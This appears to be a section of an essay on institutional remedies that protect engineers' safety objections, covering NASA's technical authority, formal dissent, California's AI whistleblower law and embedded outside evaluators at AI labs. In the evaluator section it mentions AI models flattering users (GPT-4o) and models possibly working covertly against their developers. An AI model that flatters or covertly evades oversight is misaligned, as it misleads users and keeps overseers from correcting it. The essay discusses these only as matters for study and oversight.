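When faults are rarer, an equally skilled expert looks worse because a larger share of her flags are wrong. If only one release in 200 is faulty, one flag in 26 will be right, and delaying a flagged release makes sense only if a fault would do more than 26 times as much harm as the delay. Failures that could kill someone often meet that threshold. But few managers would keep listening to an expert who was wrong 25 times out of 26, and she would probably stop speaking up, as most engineers would.

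The 80% and 10% are also assumptions, and managers seldom know such figures for their own engineers. Meehl advised measuring them, which is practical for a psychiatrist who sees hundreds of patients a year. A team that makes one release a month would get between one and two flags a year from this expert, so it would need about six years to collect ten. Some faults would stay hidden for longer than that, and the manager would wrongly record the flags raised for them as false alarms.

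Until the manager has a record, he has to guess, and what he personally stands to lose may influence the guess. At the battery company, a three-week delay would cost him his bonus, while a fire would mostly harm the hospital and its patients. He could include his own losses in the calculation, do it correctly, and still ship a pack that the company should have held.

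## What helps engineers' judgement survive measurement, and how well is it tested?

The manager at the battery company can overrule the test engineer without explaining why, and his bonus depends on the release date. His employer could change how he is paid, give the engineer a boss outside the project, let her stop a shipment herself, or require him to explain in writing why he overruled her. Disasters are too rare to show whether such remedies work, so the best evidence comes from ordinary work, where mistakes are common enough to count.

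| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No individual pay or quota tied to a metric | Neglect of unmeasured work, and gaming | A randomised experiment in factories and a staggered change at one firm |
| Right to stop work | Going ahead before anyone has investigated | A randomised trial of a scheduled pause in surgery |
| Engineers funded from outside the project | Experts who depend on the people they may have to refuse | NASA's record before and after the change |
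| Formal dissent | Objections that get no further than the immediate boss | Individual cases |
| Written reasons for overruling an expert | Objections that lose their content on the way up | Inference from accidents |
| Whistleblower law for AI staff | Fear of dismissal | In force only since January 2026 |
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Companies judging their own safety | First arrangements date from autumn 2026 |

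People keep quiet both because they fear the consequences and because they expect to be ignored, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Suppose an engineer values preventing a bad release at 100 points, expects to lose 10 points of goodwill by objecting, and thinks she has a 5% chance of changing the decision. She expects to gain 5 points and lose 10, so she says nothing. Halving that loss would only make her indifferent. If her chance of changing the decision rises to 20%, she expects to gain 20 points and will speak up without any protection.

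### Taking metrics out of individual pay

The multitask problem suggests that an employer should stop paying individuals for what it can count. The Fujian factory experiment comes closest to a controlled test of this, because it compared the same workers with and without a bonus. In the hours without one, they made fewer mistakes but also packed fewer boxes. When the medical-device firm halved its quota of AI queries, at different times in different branches, most of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Both results concern much simpler work than checking a design.

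A company can also make things worse by removing the wrong metric, as BP may have done when it dropped completed safety actions from Texas City's bonus formula but kept costs in. When people divide their time among several rewarded tasks, dropping one reward moves effort towards the tasks that are still rewarded. The battery company could therefore abolish every bonus for passed tests and still ship the pack, because the manager's bonus depends on the date. Boeing kept its bonuses in 2024 and gave safety and quality more weight in them.

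A metric may still affect careers after the bonus tied to it is removed, because managers can use it in performance reviews, as happened with Facebook's developer survey. Microsoft's decision not to build dashboards for individuals gives some protection against this. People can also keep treating a measure as if it were the goal, which is called surrogation, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. Using several measures and giving people a say in choosing the goal seem to reduce this.

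### The right to stop work

An engineer often notices a problem before she can prove it, and the schedule may not leave her time to do so. Many companies in oil, gas and construction deal with this by telling every worker that she needs no permission to stop a job she thinks is unsafe. The job then waits while someone looks into her concern.

Stopping a release is easier to justify when the first stop is short. The expert in the earlier example flagged 13.5 of every 100 releases, of which 4 were faulty, and each flag led to a delay costing $100,000. If each flag instead triggered a one-day hold costing $5,000, and the holds cleared half of the false alarms and none of the real faults, the company would catch the same faults for 30% less. The holds would cost $67,500 and the remaining 8.75 delays would cost $875,000, for a total of about $940,000 instead of $1.35 million.

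The controlled Norwegian trial of the surgical checklist tested something similar to a right to stop work. Complications fell when surgical teams paused at fixed points, but everyone on those teams expected the pause. A worker who uses a right to stop has to interrupt her colleagues on her own initiative, which is much harder, and the trial can't show how often people would do it.

An engineer with the right to stop work also has to recognise the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had that right. On the evening of the blowout, a test of whether the well was sealed showed pressure where there should have been none. The crew accepted a harmless explanation for the reading and carried on.

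The right to stop work becomes a formality if it exists mainly on a card that workers carry, or if everyone who uses it spends the next day justifying the decision. A company that sets a monthly target to encourage stops will probably get many for trivial reasons.

### Engineers with their own budget

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the accident board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to take responsibility for technical requirements and decide on every waiver to them. The board wanted this authority to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA (2013) traces both its technical authority and its protection of dissenting opinions to the board's findings.

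NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that technical authority starts with the Administrator, the head of the agency, who delegates it to officials such as the chief engineer. Only people with a formal delegation traceable to the Administrator hold it, and the project they oversee does not fund them. NASA has separate authorities for engineering, for safety, and for health and medicine. If they disagree, the dispute moves up one level at a time and can end with the Administrator, according to NASA's *General FAQs*.

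It matters who pays the engineers who can refuse a design. Boeing's authorised engineers could refuse to approve one, but the company's managers could still affect their pay. NASA engineers with technical authority can also refuse a project manager, but that manager does not pay for their posts.

The arrangement had an early test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to support the next shuttle launch because foam could still break off from part of the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them out and decided to fly, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men recorded their objections and did not appeal. The shuttle's safe return doesn't settle who was right, but their objections reached the person making the decision intact, which did not happen before the Challenger launch.

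NASA's accident record can't show whether the new structure made flights safer. The shuttle flew 113 missions up to and including Columbia's last, and two ended in disaster. It then flew 22 more, all safely, before NASA retired it in 2011. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%. NASA would have needed nearly 170 safe flights in a row before luck became an unlikely explanation, and even then the redesigned fuel tank or the new inspections in orbit might have been the reason.

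Engineers can lose their independence gradually, without anyone deciding to remove it. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) reviewed whether the technical authority still needed independent funding. The follow-up, *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018), ordered staff to identify a minimum core of independently funded posts and find the gaps. It also told them to update the documented funding sources, where required, "to match the existing practices". This may have been ordinary housekeeping, but if a project has gradually come to fund a post that was meant to be independent, correcting the document makes the records accurate but leaves the engineer dependent on the project.

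### Formal dissent

During Columbia's last flight, Rodney Rocha wrote an email but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Under a formal dissent process, an employee who goes over the boss's head is following an official procedure.

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* defines a dissent as a disagreement that someone judges important enough for higher management to review, and that she specifically asks managers to record and resolve. She must think the decision should change "for the good of NASA", which the agency interprets broadly enough to include a project's success as well as safety. In 2020 NASA changed the name to "Formal Dissent" and updated the process (NASA, 2023).

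The second condition spares managers from treating every grumble as an appeal, but it leaves the hardest step, making the request, to the employee. Someone who is uneasy and unsure, like the battery engineer, may never take it. Escalating an objection level by level also takes time, so it is of little use on the night before a launch unless the launch is delayed. NASA's safety staff have separate powers to suspend work, and NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, covers how those powers relate to dissent. The 2018 plan also required managers to communicate the route for escalating a dissent, which suggests that some staff didn't know it well.

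The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a comparable programme for what it calls differing professional opinions. An employee submits her view in writing, and a small panel examines it, including someone she has proposed. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner showed that its equipment could withstand the shaking that nearby faults might cause. The panel disagreed, he lost his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. This may have been a fair hearing for a mistaken objection or an agency protecting its earlier decision, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

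Dissent totals are also hard to interpret, because an office with no dissents may have no serious disagreements or may have frightened staff. A low success rate for dissents doesn't prove that the process is a sham, since an expert who is right three times in ten can be well worth listening to. Confidential surveys about retaliation measure fear more directly, but they record what employees expect rather than what managers do. A useful review would also follow the dissenters' careers for several years and check what happened to the equipment they were worried about.

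### Written reasons for overruling an expert

The substance of an objection can get lost without anyone rejecting it, as happened to Thiokol's first recommendation to delay Challenger and may have happened to the warnings about GPT-4o's flattery. If a manager who overrules an expert has to write down her objection and his reasons for going ahead, and she can correct his summary, both will at least know what he is rejecting.

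The battery manager would have to write something like: "One cell ran warmer than its neighbours. We have not tested packs after cold storage. I am shipping because the temperature stayed within limits." He might still ship, but he would have trouble claiming later that the engineer's question had been answered by forty passed tests. The record would also help the company learn whose doubts deserve attention and how often managers were right to overrule them.

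The shuttle programme is also the best argument against relying on this remedy. Marshall waived its launch constraint on O-ring erosion for six flights in a row, so having to write a waiver did not make anyone stop. A manager can copy "risk reviewed and accepted" from one form to the next as easily as the hurried engineer copied last year's hazard analysis. Copying would be harder if each reason had to include a prediction to check later, such as how much erosion the next flight should show. Such a rule could have automatically cancelled the earlier reasoning in April 1985, when erosion far exceeded the model's prediction.

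### California's law for AI employees

Until recently, AI companies' staff had few protections designed for them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, gave some of them such protections. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*.

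California's new AI law forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish covered employees for reporting a violation of the law or a catastrophic risk. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) defines such a risk as a threat to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the bill summary on Plural Policy, employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of that kind, or that the company has broken the law. A court can award lawyers' fees to an employee who sues over a violation and wins.

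Parts of the law address employees' belief that reporting is futile, as well as their fear of retaliation. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee on its investigation every month and give its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter. An employee's concern can therefore reach the board without passing through the manager whose launch it threatens. But a company could meet the monthly duty by repeatedly telling the employee that the matter is under review. It must also notify employees of their rights in writing each year and have them acknowledge the notice, but these acknowledgements don't show whether anyone feels safer.

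The high threshold excludes most of the publicly known objections in AI development. The testers who disliked GPT-4o's manner would have struggled to describe it as a specific danger to 50 lives. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. These protections do not allow an employee to stop a release.

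A dispute at OpenAI also showed a limit to the legal protection for employees who speak out. Around the end of September 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at LawAI, as saying that existing law protects Californians who disclose information to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose it to private groups or the press.

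The public doesn't know exactly what the three shared, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was justified in dismissing them. The three also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. That could be true even if the company was right, because an engineer who can't tell what is allowed has good reason to avoid saying even things that are.

### Outside evaluators in AI companies

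In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Having evaluators inside the companies addresses the problem of AI companies choosing their own tests and reporting their own results, and lets outsiders examine a model earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

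The companies soon had doubts about editorial independence, or at least its details. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports.

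Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

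Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological section of a risk report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. An evaluator that could lose other business with the company it evaluates is in much the same position as an engineer whose manager sets her salary.

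METR has published a conclusion from inside Anthropic that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk had been redacted (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The arrangement let outsiders report bad news, but readers could not check part of the reasoning.

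OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower terms. The blogger thezvi quotes many of those terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
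| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Evaluators should hear from an engineer whose manager has dismissed her objection, but if she isn't on the list, her employer would have to know she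 was talking to them.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told the broadcaster that evaluators also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack. The Model Behavior team had discussed GPT-4o's flattery there, so an evaluator who saw only the formal test report might have learned as little about it as OpenAI says its decision-makers did. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

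Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the programme because OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident were also short of time. They had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators with too little time can end up like the reviewers of the Nimrod safety case, whose approval reassured people although they had not done the reading.

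By late November, neither company had announced any terms that let an evaluator block a release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluations as informing a decision that the developer makes. Publishing findings can still put pressure on a company, but publication may come after the launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in real decisions.

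Measuring how much influence the warnings have would require comparing them with what OpenAI did next. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's first four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Those commitments include its 2025 promise to block launches on qualitative evidence. OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, and Transluce would be told how test results affect decisions to release a model.
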